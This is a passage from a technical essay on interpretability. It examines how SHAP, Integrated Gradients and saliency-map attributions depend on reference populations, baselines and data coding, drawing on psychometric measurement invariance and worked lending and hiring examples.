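| Order of the features within one input | Can change: (4, 3) becomes (0, 3) | Can change: (2, 4) becomes (4, 0) |
| Order of two inputs | Survives | Survives if both have the same x₂ and m₂ + x₂ keeps its sign |
| Difference between two inputs | Survives (4 both times) | Changes (2 becomes 4) |
| Ratio of two inputs' scores | Changes (8 to 4 becomes 4 to 0) | Survives if both have the same x₂ and m₂ + x₂ is not zero |

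The example is small, but the mechanism is general. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) shows that the Shapley rule splits an interaction between two features half and half. What counts as interaction depends on the reference, though. Measured from the averages, the product is

$$x_1x_2 = m_1m_2 + m_2(x_1 - m_1) + m_1(x_2 - m_2) + (x_1 - m_1)(x_2 - m_2)$$

and x₁ receives the second term and half of the last. Raising m₂ moves credit from the shared term to the term that belongs to x₁ alone. In a regression with products of every pair of features, a model for which *Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models* (2023) derives marginal Shapley values, the slope for each feature depends in this way on the reference average of every feature it interacts with.

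Correlation in the reference population has a milder effect on the product. It lowers each score by half the covariance of the two features, whatever the input, so it changes only the intercept. In the earlier example with the model ab, the covariance was 0.25, so each score fell by 0.125, from 0.375 to 0.25.

Interactions also affect comparisons between groups that share a model and a reference. By analogy with questionnaires, the score for x₁ is invariant if its distribution at each value of x₁ is the same in both groups. With m₂ = 2, the slope is 1 in a group that saves nothing and 3 in a group that saves 400 dollars a month, so the condition fails. It would be too weak to require only that people with identical values on all features get identical scores, because any exact method with a fixed model and reference ensures this.

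*CLE-SH* (2024), a software package for the statistical analysis of SHAP scores, offers t tests and similar tests of whether scores differ between groups such as men and women. In an additive model with a single reference, a significant difference in a feature's average score means that the groups differ in that feature. If the model has interactions, the difference may come from other features. If the analyst explains each group against its own members, a t test on a linear model should find no significant difference, however different the groups are, for the same reason that the lender's chart stayed flat with a redrawn reference.

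### How far the analogy goes

Psychologists assume that a trait exists apart from the questionnaire used to measure it. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) adopt a definition by Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and changes in that attribute cause changes in the result. It is unclear what that attribute would be for a feature attribution. Taimeskhanov and Garreau find no consensus on what a correct explanation is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that people use SHAP to learn which features are responsible for an output, although SHAP estimates a different quantity.

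If an attribution is just the result of its formula, the applicant's scores of 4 and 0 are both correct but measure different things. The template's notion of bias then no longer applies, because neither score is a distorted measurement of what the other measures. The template can still be used to check whether two scores may be subtracted or ranked, since that depends on slopes and intercepts, whatever the scores measure. Some facts also don't depend on any attribution method. The lender's model outputs 4 points less if the applicant's tenure drops from three years to one, so an analyst who takes the score of 0 to mean that tenure makes no difference is wrong about the model.

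A feature's value is recorded, whereas a trait has to be inferred. Psychologists therefore need several items to tell a difference in the trait from a difference in the intercept, while an analyst can plot the attribution score against the feature's value and read off both slope and intercept. The analyst can also explain the same input twice with two references, which is like giving one person the same questionnaire as a member of two cultures. Attributions have no counterpart to the common factor. Each has its own feature, so there is no reason to expect the scores to correlate as items do, and a factor model fitted to them would test something else. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) likewise concludes that measurement invariance methods, which rest on techniques such as confirmatory factor analysis, do not apply directly to neural networks.

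Researchers also use invariance tests mostly to compare group averages, whereas an attribution explains a single prediction. Sočan found an obstacle to comparing individuals, which comes from noise in the scores. Exact attributions have no such noise, so scalar invariance is enough for comparing individual attributions in a linear model.

A similar problem arises when features interact. Suppose half of a group saves nothing and half saves 400 dollars a month, and m₂ is again 2. The slopes are 1 and 3, so nobody in the group has the average slope of 2. A test on averages can therefore support a statement about the group but provide little information about its members.

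Average saliency maps can be similar across groups even when individual maps vary widely. In *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease and compared its average saliency maps across five ethnic groups, scoring similarity from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. With one of their two methods, each group's average map had a mean similarity of 0.89 to 0.92 to those of the other groups, but individual maps had a similarity of only 0.53 to 0.57 to their own group's average. They rescaled every map to sum to one, which removes differences in overall strength, so their comparison comes closest to a configural test. It shows that the maps highlight the same regions of the eye on average.

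The last difference is that an exact method has no noise term. It returns the same scores every time, so there is nothing to test for strict invariance, which requires equal noise. Significance tests are also much less useful. If two references give slopes of 1 and 1.01, the slopes are different, and the analyst has to decide whether 0.01 matters. Noise returns, and the statistical part of the template becomes useful again, when software estimates SHAP scores from a sample, as in the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, or when the explained inputs are themselves a sample from a larger population.

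### Precedents

Researchers have borrowed from psychometrics before, but mostly to study reliability. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) examined measures of how faithful saliency maps are. Most of these measures replace pixels in order of their saliency scores and record how fast the network's confidence falls. The paper offers an analogy, which it calls imperfect, in which the network is the person taking the tests, each saliency method is a test, and each image is a rater who gives all the tests. A reliable measure should rank the methods in the same order on every image.

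The test used 10,000 small photographs, one network, four saliency methods and an edge detector, which traces outlines and ignores the network. Krippendorff's α measures how well the images agree on the ranking of the methods. It is 1 if all images give the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48. Without the edge detector, which ranked more consistently than the real methods, the highest was 0.37.

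The measures also ranked the methods differently. Gradient times input came out best when Tomsett and colleagues replaced the top-scored pixels first, using the dataset's average color, but last when they started with the lowest-scored pixels. The edge detector was among the best in that second test. They left out test-retest reliability because their methods and network were deterministic. They tested only one network and task, so their results show that such measures can be unreliable, not that they always are.

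In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) applied two of these reliability tests to new measures. They put four photographs in a grid, two of them from the target class, and checked whether a method placed its positive scores on those two. For one network, α reached 0.88 on grids of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on a wide range of classes. For a smaller network, it stayed below 0.6. The methods' ranking mostly differed between datasets, so good agreement within one distribution of images does not guarantee that the same method will come first in another.

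AI researchers have begun to apply invariance in the stricter sense to the test scores of language models. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times and compared its loadings with published ones from 470 people. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" loaded on open-mindedness at 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in the human answers and about 6% in the model's. They concede that treating repeated answers from one model as a population is open to dispute. They also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

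Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compared how 102 language models answered the same 250 mathematics questions in 11 languages. In one of the models they fitted, the chance of a correct answer depends on

$$\text{discrimination} \times (\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})$$

which is the form of a Linear SHAP score, with the discrimination as the weight and the difficulty as the reference average. Raising a reference average is thus like setting a harder question. Translation did not act like a change of reference, however. The average correlation between two languages was about 0.5 for difficulty but only about 0.1 for discrimination, so the slopes carried over worse than the zero points. Dhar and colleagues also refitted the model on separate halves of the language models and found strong agreement within each language, which makes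 estimation noise an unlikely explanation.

A test can also compare groups of questions instead of groups of test-takers. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, asked whether the same features of a question's wording predict its difficulty in science and in other subjects. Only one of nine differences survived all their corrections. A higher density of named entities made science questions harder but had no effect in other subjects. They call this an analogue of measurement invariance, "not invariance itself". *FairTree* (2026) applies psychometric ideas to the model's behavior. It audits machine-learning models across subgroups by adapting a method for finding test items that work differently between groups.

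The nearest precedent for attributions themselves is a definition of fairness. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call an explanation method fair if

$$P(E \mid x_{\text{rel}}, A = a) = P(E \mid x_{\text{rel}}, A = b)$$

where E is the explanation, A a protected attribute such as gender, and x_rel the features relevant to the task. This is the psychologists' condition with the relevant features in the place of the trait. It does not distinguish between levels, so an explanation that is off by a known constant fails it just as one with different slopes does.

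One of the training methods they survey comes close to separating the levels. It computes Integrated Gradients for each group from that group's own average input, taken among people with the same outcome, and penalizes the model when the attributions differ between groups. For a linear model, the penalty reduces to

$$\sum_i w_i^2\,(m_{i,1} - m_{i,0})^2$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the two groups' averages. Each term is the squared gap between two intercepts, so the penalty measures how badly scalar invariance fails. If the lender's two groups average (1, 1) and (3, 1), it is (2 × 2)² = 16, all of it from years in the job. Training can reduce it by lowering the weight on tenure, which changes people's predictions. Using one baseline for both groups would close the gap without changing the model. The penalty makes sense if the aim is to make the model rely less on features in which the groups differ,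 but a lender who only wants comparable explanations has no need to retrain.

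## The baseline input in gradient-based methods

Integrated Gradients requires the user to choose a baseline x′, which appears in the formula as the start of the path and in the multiplier xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the calculation for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black image as the baseline, the gradient is computed at 500 copies of a photograph, ranging from completely black to full brightness. The network's output for the correct class rises steeply over the darkest copies and then flattens, so most of the credit comes from copies that still look almost black. The baseline therefore affects both the multiplier and which gradients the method uses.

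Because of the multiplier, a feature that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it. Suppose a network recognizes killer whales by white patches next to black skin. A two-pixel version is f = p − q + 1, where p and q are brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a photograph with p = 1 and q = 0, the output is 2. With a black baseline the scores are (1, 0), so the black skin gets no credit. With a white baseline they are (0, 1). The output is 1 at both baselines, so both sets of scores satisfy completeness with the same total.

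In the maps of Sturmfels and colleagues, the black parts of a real killer whale likewise stay unmarked against a black baseline. A baseline is meant to give absent features no credit, but black, which stands for absence here, is also the color of some objects. The same problem occurs in tabular data. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with an all-zero baseline, a patient with that level would get a score of zero for blood sugar. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, therefore look for baselines that make medical sense.

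### Two networks that differ only in coding

What zero means also depends on how the data were coded, as with the man whose gender scored 0 or −10. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two networks that make the same predictions from differently coded images. They trained the first on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixels coded from 0 to 1. It had three layers of 1,024 neurons and classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The second takes the same digits with pixels coded from −1 to 0.

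They did not train the second network. Each neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b₁ before anything else happens. If every input moves by a fixed vector m, changing the constant to b₂ = b₁ − w·m cancels the move:

$$w\cdot(x + m) + b_2 = w\cdot x + w\cdot m + b_1 - w\cdot m = w\cdot x + b_1$$

All later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the predictions and gradients are identical. In this experiment m is −1 for every pixel.

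The lender can do the same by counting tenure from the end of the first year in the job. The new feature is a′ = a − 1, and the model becomes f = 2a′ + b + 2. The applicant whose input was (3, 4) now has the input (2, 4) and still scores 10.

| Method | Lender's applicant, old and new coding | MNIST maps, every pixel shifted by −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) and (2, 1) | Same |
| Gradient times input | (6, 4) and (4, 4) | Different |
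| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (6, 4) and (4, 4) | Different |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline at the lowest value in the data | (6, 4) and (6, 4) | Same |

For images, the lowest value in the data is black. The software looks up this value after the recoding, so the black baseline moves from 0 to −1 along with the pixels.

Kindermans and colleagues also tested Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, relative to a reference point in each layer. Its maps differed between the networks when the reference point was zero. PatternAttribution, which derives the reference point from how the data vary, produced maps that agreed between the networks. SmoothGrad, which averages any method's maps over noisy copies of the input, behaved like the method it averaged.

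The agreement for the black baseline did not survive a less regular shift. When m was a checkerboard instead of a constant, the checkerboard showed up in the maps of gradient times input and of Integrated Gradients with every baseline they tried. They then designed a shift to produce a particular map. Gradient times input returns a chosen map ŝ for one image if

$$m = \frac{\hat s}{\partial f_1/\partial x} - x$$

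because the shifted image x + m times the gradient is then ŝ. They chose a hand-drawn cat and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction, so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps of gradient times input and of Integrated Gradients with both black and zero baselines, though the network's prediction had not changed. PatternAttribution was again unaffected. Anybody would notice a cat on top of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that nobody would spot an equivalent manipulation of a model for sound or language so easily.

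### When an explanation should follow the coding

Kindermans and colleagues derive an axiom from these results, called input invariance. It requires an attribution method to be sensitive to the same input transformations as the model, so a transformation that does not affect the model should not change the explanation.

The axiom is sensible, but the MNIST result is weaker evidence against Integrated Gradients than it looks. The digits are white on black. Zero means black in the first coding and white in the second, so a baseline of zeros is a different image in each. The method compared the digit with a black image in the first case and a white image in the second, where the white strokes get no credit because they match the baseline. Both attributions are correct, and the mistake is to use a baseline of zeros without checking which image it represents.

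Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, makes a similar objection, that the black baseline moves with the data while the zero baseline has to stay put. When Tan moved the zero baseline by the same amount as the pixels, the original map came back. The algebra shows that this works for any shift. If the input and the baseline both move by m, their difference stays the same, and so do the gradients along the path:

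$$(x_i + m_i) - (x'_i + m_i) = x_i - x'_i, \qquad \frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x_i}(z + m) = \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i}(z)$$

Tan nevertheless reports that moving the baseline failed for a cross-shaped shift, and concludes that such a shift produces an entirely new model. That contradicts the algebra. Tan's supporting argument covers only uniformly gray images, so it excludes the correctly moved baseline, which has a cross on it.

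The checkerboard result has the same cause. A baseline set to the lowest pixel value in the shifted data is a uniform image, whereas the equivalent of the original black baseline is a checkerboard. The uniform baseline lacks the checkerboard, and removing that pattern can change the second network's output, so the method assigns attribution to the pattern. This is misleading as an explanation of why the network classified an image as a 7 rather than a 2, because every image in the data has the same checkerboard.

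Which methods pass also depends on the transformation. If the lender records tenure in months, the model becomes f = (months)/6 + b. The gradient for tenure falls from 2 to 1/6, while gradient times input stays at 36/6 = 6. So the gradient passes under a shift but fails under a rescaling, and gradient times input does the opposite. Integrated Gradients passes both tests if the baseline represents the same person in both codings.

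Even that is not enough when the recoding is nonlinear. The earlier savings model multiplies the number of months by the monthly amount in hundreds of dollars. For somebody who has saved 100 dollars a month for four months, with a baseline of one month and no savings, Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to the number of months and 2.5 to the monthly amount. If the data contain the logarithm of the number of months instead, and the model is adjusted to match, the attributions are about 1.84 and 2.16. They change because Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, and a straight line in one coding is a curve in the other. SHAP with the same baseline as its only reference gives 1.5 and 2.5 in both codings, because it runs the model only on combinations of the baseline and input values. In simulations on tabular data, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem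 in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) finds that common ways of scaling and encoding features affect the quality of explanations.

A reasonable rule is that an explanation should stay the same when the same values are only encoded differently and the model has been adjusted to match. But if a new camera brightens every photograph and nobody adjusts the network, its predictions may change, and the explanations should change with them.

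The two cases are easy to confuse because many analysts preprocess their data by subtracting the average from each column, which turns a baseline of zeros into the average case. If the averages move from (1, 1) to (3, 1) and the lender adjusts the model to match, the predictions stay the same and the code still specifies a baseline of zeros. But the applicant's scores change from (4, 3) to (0, 3), as they did for SHAP with a new reference.

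### What each baseline assumes

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to black. Each fills in a missing feature differently:

| Baseline | Assumed value of a missing pixel | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Constant color | The same value everywhere | No credit for pixels of that color |
| Maximum distance | The allowed value furthest from the real one | The baseline still shows the object's outline |
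| Blurred | An average of the pixel and its neighbors | Favors edges and fine detail over even areas |
| Uniform noise | Any allowed value, with equal probability | Pixels that happen to match get no credit |
| Gaussian noise | Something near the real value | As for uniform noise, and more often |
| Average of the data | The typical value | Little credit for typical values |
| Local | A value from an input that the model treats alike | Can miss what all such inputs have in common |
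| Maximum entropy | Whatever leaves the model most undecided | Differs from model to model |

*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* argues that constant, averaged and blurred baselines introduce assumptions about color, texture or fine detail that do not match how the model behaves.

Another problem with using the average as the baseline is that a low score may mean only that the input is close to average. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) illustrates this with the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solution circles around two separate lobes. With the average state as the baseline, all three variables get low scores near the center. The paper also warns that an average state may never occur in reality, but it considers an explicit baseline an advantage because it makes clear what question is being asked.

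Some analysts average the scores over many baselines instead. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) did this for a network that distinguishes collisions producing a hypothetical heavy quark from ten kinds of ordinary collision. Zero represents absence poorly in such data, because an angle of zero is a specific direction and some quantities can never be zero. They computed scores for 5,000 simulated quark events, once from a baseline of zeros and once averaged over 200 ordinary collisions, then retrained the network on only the top-scored features. The features chosen with averaged baselines gave higher accuracy until about 15 features were included, after which the choice of baseline made little difference.

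This is evidence for using the averaged baseline to choose features. It is weaker evidence that the scores describe the original network, since a retrained network may use the same features differently. The averaged baseline also suits the physicists' question, because they want to know how the quark events differ from ordinary ones. *FRInGe* (2026) describes averaging as a way to reduce dependence on any one baseline, but the analyst still has to choose which population to average over, as the next section discusses.

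*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) motivates local baselines with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. From a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The paper calls these scores misleading because the first feature matters three times as much as the second at both points. Its method groups the training images by the network's outputs, draws baselines from the input's group, and averages the resulting scores.

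The objection holds if the question is what matters near the input. But (2.5, 3.5) correctly measures the features' contributions relative to the zero baseline, because the second feature added more on the way from 0 to 1.5. A very local baseline also brings back the problem that Integrated Gradients was meant to solve. For the network that goes flat at 1, an input of 2 gets a score of zero from a baseline of 1.5. Yang and colleagues expect a large enough sample of neighbors to include some that differ enough to avoid this.

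Baselines that depend on the input have a more serious drawback when scores are compared between inputs. Suppose the lender compares each applicant with somebody who has one year less in both the job and the home. Every applicant then gets (2, 1), whether they have been in the job for two years or twenty. The scores don't reflect the difference in tenure because each applicant is measured against their own baseline. Blurred, maximum-distance and Gaussian baselines also change with the input. They may produce good maps of single photographs, but analysts should check how far the baselines differ before comparing the size of scores across photographs.

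Sturmfels and colleagues compared several of these baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They replaced the top-scored pixels with either the average color or a blurred version, and recorded how fast the output for the correct class fell. Baselines drawn from the training images and from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when pixels were removed by blurring. In a second test, which removed a box around the center of each map's scores, all the baselines performed similarly and only slightly better than random scores. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest this is because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph.

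They do not say which baseline is best. They ran every baseline with 500 samples, although baselines drawn from a distribution need more samples than constant ones, and they call their settings for blur and noise somewhat arbitrary. People also cannot determine the best baseline by looking at the attribution maps. In one demonstration, they changed MNIST so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the digit. A network trained on these images relied heavily on the corner, and Integrated Gradients averaged over training images showed this. Yet the maps from an edge detector, which ignores the network, matched human expectations better.

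### Baselines with a neutral prediction

Another approach is to choose the baseline by the model's output on it instead of by how it looks. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that this output is close to zero. The scores then sum to roughly the prediction, so a reader can ignore the baseline. They suggest a black image for object recognition and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding.

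*Rethink Baseline of Integrated Gradients from the Perspective of Shapley Value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) objects that an input of zero need not give an output of zero, as with f = x + 1, and that several inputs may give an output of zero, as with f = x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. In the second example, all three baselines give the same score (6 at x = 4, for instance), because completeness assigns the whole change in output to the only feature. With two or more features, the choice among zero-output baselines can change the scores.

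Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, argues that analysts should choose a comparison that fits their question, but often choose one for convenience. If the question is why the model gives this output rather than its average prediction, the natural reference is a set of real cases with predictions close to that average. The argument concerns Shapley values, but it applies equally to a single baseline.

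In the lender's model, with population averages of (1, 1), the average prediction is 3. Applicants at (1, 1), (0, 3) and (1.5, 0) all have that prediction, and from these baselines the applicant at (3, 4) gets attributions of (4, 3), (6, 1) and (3, 4) respectively. Neutrality fixes the total at 7 but not how it is split between the features. If real cases are used, as Hentschel proposes, the data determine how the candidate baselines are weighted. But two populations with the same average prediction can still give different scores if neutral applicants mostly have short tenure in one and new addresses in the other.

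Tan defines neutrality in a third way, as the input whose predicted class probabilities have the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An optimizer searches for this input. On small artificial tabular datasets, where Tan knew which features mattered, baselines near that point gave attribution scores closest to the truth.

These definitions part ways when the average outcome changes. Suppose a model predicts the probability of a disease, and its predictions average 10% in one hospital and 30% in another with sicker patients. Consider a patient with a prediction of 30%:

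| Prediction at the baseline | Sum of the scores, first hospital | Sum of the scores, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's average | +20 points | 0 |
| Near zero | About +30 points | About +30 points |
| 50%, most undecided | −20 points | −20 points |

If the baseline is each hospital's average, the same patient's scores can't be compared between hospitals, though they correctly show that the patient is at high risk in one hospital and typical of the other. Fixed baselines keep the scores comparable, but doctors can't use those scores to see which patients are unusual for their hospital.

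If the disease instead becomes three times as common among the same kinds of patients, and nobody retrains the model, its average prediction stays at 10%. The scores will still explain why this patient's predicted risk is above 10%, even though the actual average is now 30%. Analysts who want "neutral" to refer to actual outcomes would have to detect the change in recorded outcomes, because the model's outputs won't reveal it.

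The average-based definition gives more stable scores when retraining lowers every prediction by the same amount. If the lender's model becomes f = 2a + b − 2, an applicant at the averages of (1, 1) is still neutral, and the scores remain (4, 3). Under the near-zero rule, the baseline (0, 0) no longer qualifies because its output is now −2. Baselines of (1, 0) and (0, 2) do qualify, but they change the scores from (6, 4) to (4, 4) and (6, 2), respectively.

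### The baseline used for scoring

Because the arguments do not settle which baseline to use, researchers often turn to faithfulness measures like those that Tomsett and colleagues examined. Deletion replaces features in order from highest score to lowest, and a faster fall in the model's output is better. Insertion starts from an image with every feature replaced and restores the features in the same order. Both measures need a replacement value for missing features, so they also require choosing a baseline.

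For a linear model, the consequence is easy to derive. Replacing feature i with a value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is exactly the Integrated Gradients score with r as the baseline. The test therefore rewards whichever attribution uses the same baseline as the test. The lender's applicant starts at 10:

| Replacement values | Output when a goes first | Output when b goes first | Better order |
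|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4, then 0 | 6, then 0 | a first, as in (6, 4) |
| (3, 1) | 10, then 7 | 7, then 7 | b first, as in (0, 3) |

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that this affects contests between methods. For linear models, they prove that replacing features with zeros favors gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and two methods that mask parts of the input. Adding random noise to the features favors the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. (Their noise is never negative, so it raises the output wherever the weight is positive. Strictly, the gradient's order then gives the fastest change and not the fastest fall, but it remains true that only the weights count and the feature values drop out.)

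Picard and colleagues then scored 14,000 explanations of ResNet50, a widely used image network, with 11 replacements, including zeros, noise, average colors and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking under Deletion varied strongly with the replacement. The ranking under Insertion was much steadier, but about 80% of the Insertion score came from images far from the network's training data. They argue that Insertion mostly rewards methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data again. Insertion was less steady on a second network with a different architecture. Other researchers had proposed subtracting one score from the other, but this did not remove the dependence on the replacement.

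That explains why the blurred baseline did well when Sturmfels and colleagues removed pixels by blurring. It also weakens Tan's comparison, which replaces pixels with the maximum-entropy baseline, one of the baselines being compared. On one MNIST network, that baseline averaged 0.321 against 0.272 for the zero baseline, where higher is better. On another, it scored lower than the zero baseline, 0.511 to 0.531, even though the test favored it.

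The baseline used to compute the attribution can also change the ranking. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored three versions of Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs with DiffID, a measure by Yang and colleagues that combines Insertion and Deletion. Guided Integrated Gradients follows a path that adapts to the model's gradients, and the paper's own spectral version moves from coarse to fine detail.

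| Baseline used by the attribution | Standard | Guided | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average color | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Higher scores are better, and the three methods rank in a different order with each baseline. Some gaps are small enough to be noise in a sample of 500. But changing the baseline from zeros to blur nearly doubles the standard version's score. That is a larger gain than keeping the baseline of zeros and switching to the guided version.

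Picard and colleagues propose a replacement that depends on the network but not on the photograph. They search for an image that brings the activity just before the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, so that it carries no information for the network. The usual blanks fail this test, since ResNet50 assigns several of them to a class with high confidence. Realistic fill-ins from an image generator can leave in the information they are meant to remove. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, the generator will replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues' image removed more information than the standard replacements while staying closer to the training data. However, it differs visibly from network to network, so a difference in scores between two models, or between one model before and after retraining, may come partly from the change of image.

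## The comparison population in Shapley explanations

SHAP compares the input with a reference population instead of a single baseline, but somebody still has to choose that population. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, trace the difficulties of estimating SHAP scores largely to two decisions about which distribution to draw the missing features from and how many subsets of features to evaluate. More computing power makes it possible to evaluate more subsets, but it doesn't help with choosing the distribution.

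### An average of single comparisons

Merrick and Taly prove that an attribution against a population is the average of the attributions against each of its members. With a single reference case r, every missing feature takes its value from r, so the output for a subset S is

$$v_r(S) = f(x_S,\, r_{\bar S})$$

For a population D, the output for S is the average of v_r(S) over its members. The Shapley formula multiplies differences between such outputs by fixed weights w_S, which depend on the number of features and not on r. The average can therefore move to the front:

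$$\phi_i(D) = \sum_S w_S\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\bigl[v_r(S\cup\{i\}) - v_r(S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\bigl[\phi_i(r)\bigr]$$

Herren and colleagues reach the same result through regression. SHAP scores are the coefficients of a regression whose inputs record which features are present, and stacking the regressions for n reference cases gives the average of the n sets of coefficients. Merrick and Taly's proof requires marginal values, because with conditional values the group that supplies the missing features changes from one subset of features to the next.

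Their main example is a moving company whose model screens applicants on two yes/no features: whether they are male and whether they lift well. The model outputs 1 (hire) for men who lift well and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the company wants to explain the output of 1 for one such man. Of its applicants, 10% are women who don't lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 50% are men who do.

When he is compared with a woman who doesn't lift well, neither of his two features would be enough alone, so they share the credit equally. When he is compared with a man who doesn't lift well, lifting gets all the credit. When he is compared with another man who lifts well, there is no difference to explain. The table also shows a mirrored pool, in which women who lift well replace the men who don't.

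| Reference case | Scores (male, lifting) | Share of first pool | Share of mirrored pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not a good lifter | (½, ½) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Man, not a good lifter | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Woman, good lifter | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Man, good lifter | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average scores | | (0.05, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.05) |

The full Shapley formula leads to the same conclusion. In the first pool, the expected output is 0.5 with both features missing, 0.5 with only "male" present, 0.9 with only "good lifter" present, and 1 with both present. The score for being male is ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.05.

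The model treats its two features identically and the man has both, yet one score is nine times the other, and the two scores swap in the mirrored pool. Merrick and Taly explain that the scores differ because the features are not equally common in the pool. An auditor who took the score of 0.05 to mean that the model hardly uses sex would be badly wrong, because the model rejects every woman.

For this man, the score for being male is the share of applicants who lift well but are not male, plus half the share who have neither feature. Both scores therefore depend on the makeup of the applicant pool. If more men who lift well apply, both scores shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays at nine to one. The ratio changes only when the mix among the rejected applicants changes.

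To save computation, an analyst might compare the man with one average applicant instead of averaging over comparisons with individual applicants. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, warn that this is wrong for non-linear models. In the first pool, the average applicant has a value of 0.9 for being male and 0.5 for being a good lifter. If the model is written as the product of its two features, comparing the man with this average applicant gives attributions of (0.075, 0.475), which sum to 0.55 instead of the correct 0.5.

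Merrick and Taly take the decomposition to mean that a SHAP attribution explains why a model made one prediction rather than certain others. They draw on psychological research finding that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with outcomes they consider normal. A student who asks why grading software gave a B+ would want a comparison with work that got an A−, not with all the work submitted. In the moving company example, it is true that the man stands out from the rejected applicants in the first pool mostly because he lifts well, and also true that he stands out in the mirrored pool mostly because he is a man.

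### The same person against different populations

The effect also appears in real data. Merrick and Taly trained a model on loans from Lending Club, an online lender, to predict from five features whether a borrower would default. It gave one high-income applicant a default risk of 0.28, high enough for a rejection:

| Feature | Score against all applicants | Score against accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
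| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average prediction in the population | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Three features go from about zero to a positive score, so the comparison fails even configural invariance when scores are rounded to two decimals. Merrick and Taly prefer the second column for explaining the rejection, because a rejected applicant who asks why isn't asking how they differ from other rejected applicants.

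*Do Not Explain Without Context* (Woźnica, Pękala et al., 2021) splits the comparison population by whether borrowers defaulted or repaid. Its model predicts loan delinquency from ten variables, and the paper explains the prediction for one applicant who had defaulted but whose prediction was close to the median. Monthly income was the most important variable when the applicant was compared with all applicants or only with those who had repaid. Compared with those who had defaulted, the number of payments over 90 days late and the share of available credit in use both mattered more than income, and the attribution for credit use changed sign.

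Woźnica and colleagues put the similarity between the first two explanations down to the small number of defaulters. The decomposition makes this exact. If a share p of the reference population defaulted, then

$$\phi_i(\text{all}) = p\,\phi_i(\text{defaulters}) + (1-p)\,\phi_i(\text{payers})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an applicant's credit use scores +0.04 against payers and −0.06 against defaulters. Its score against all applicants is then positive if fewer than 40% of them default and negative if more than 40% do. A bad recession could therefore reverse the sign even if the model, the applicant and the kind of people who default all stayed the same.

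The same identity lets an analyst who stores the score against each reference case, and not only the average, calculate the score against a different mix of those cases by reweighting the stored scores. This works as long as the old population contains every kind of case found in the new one.

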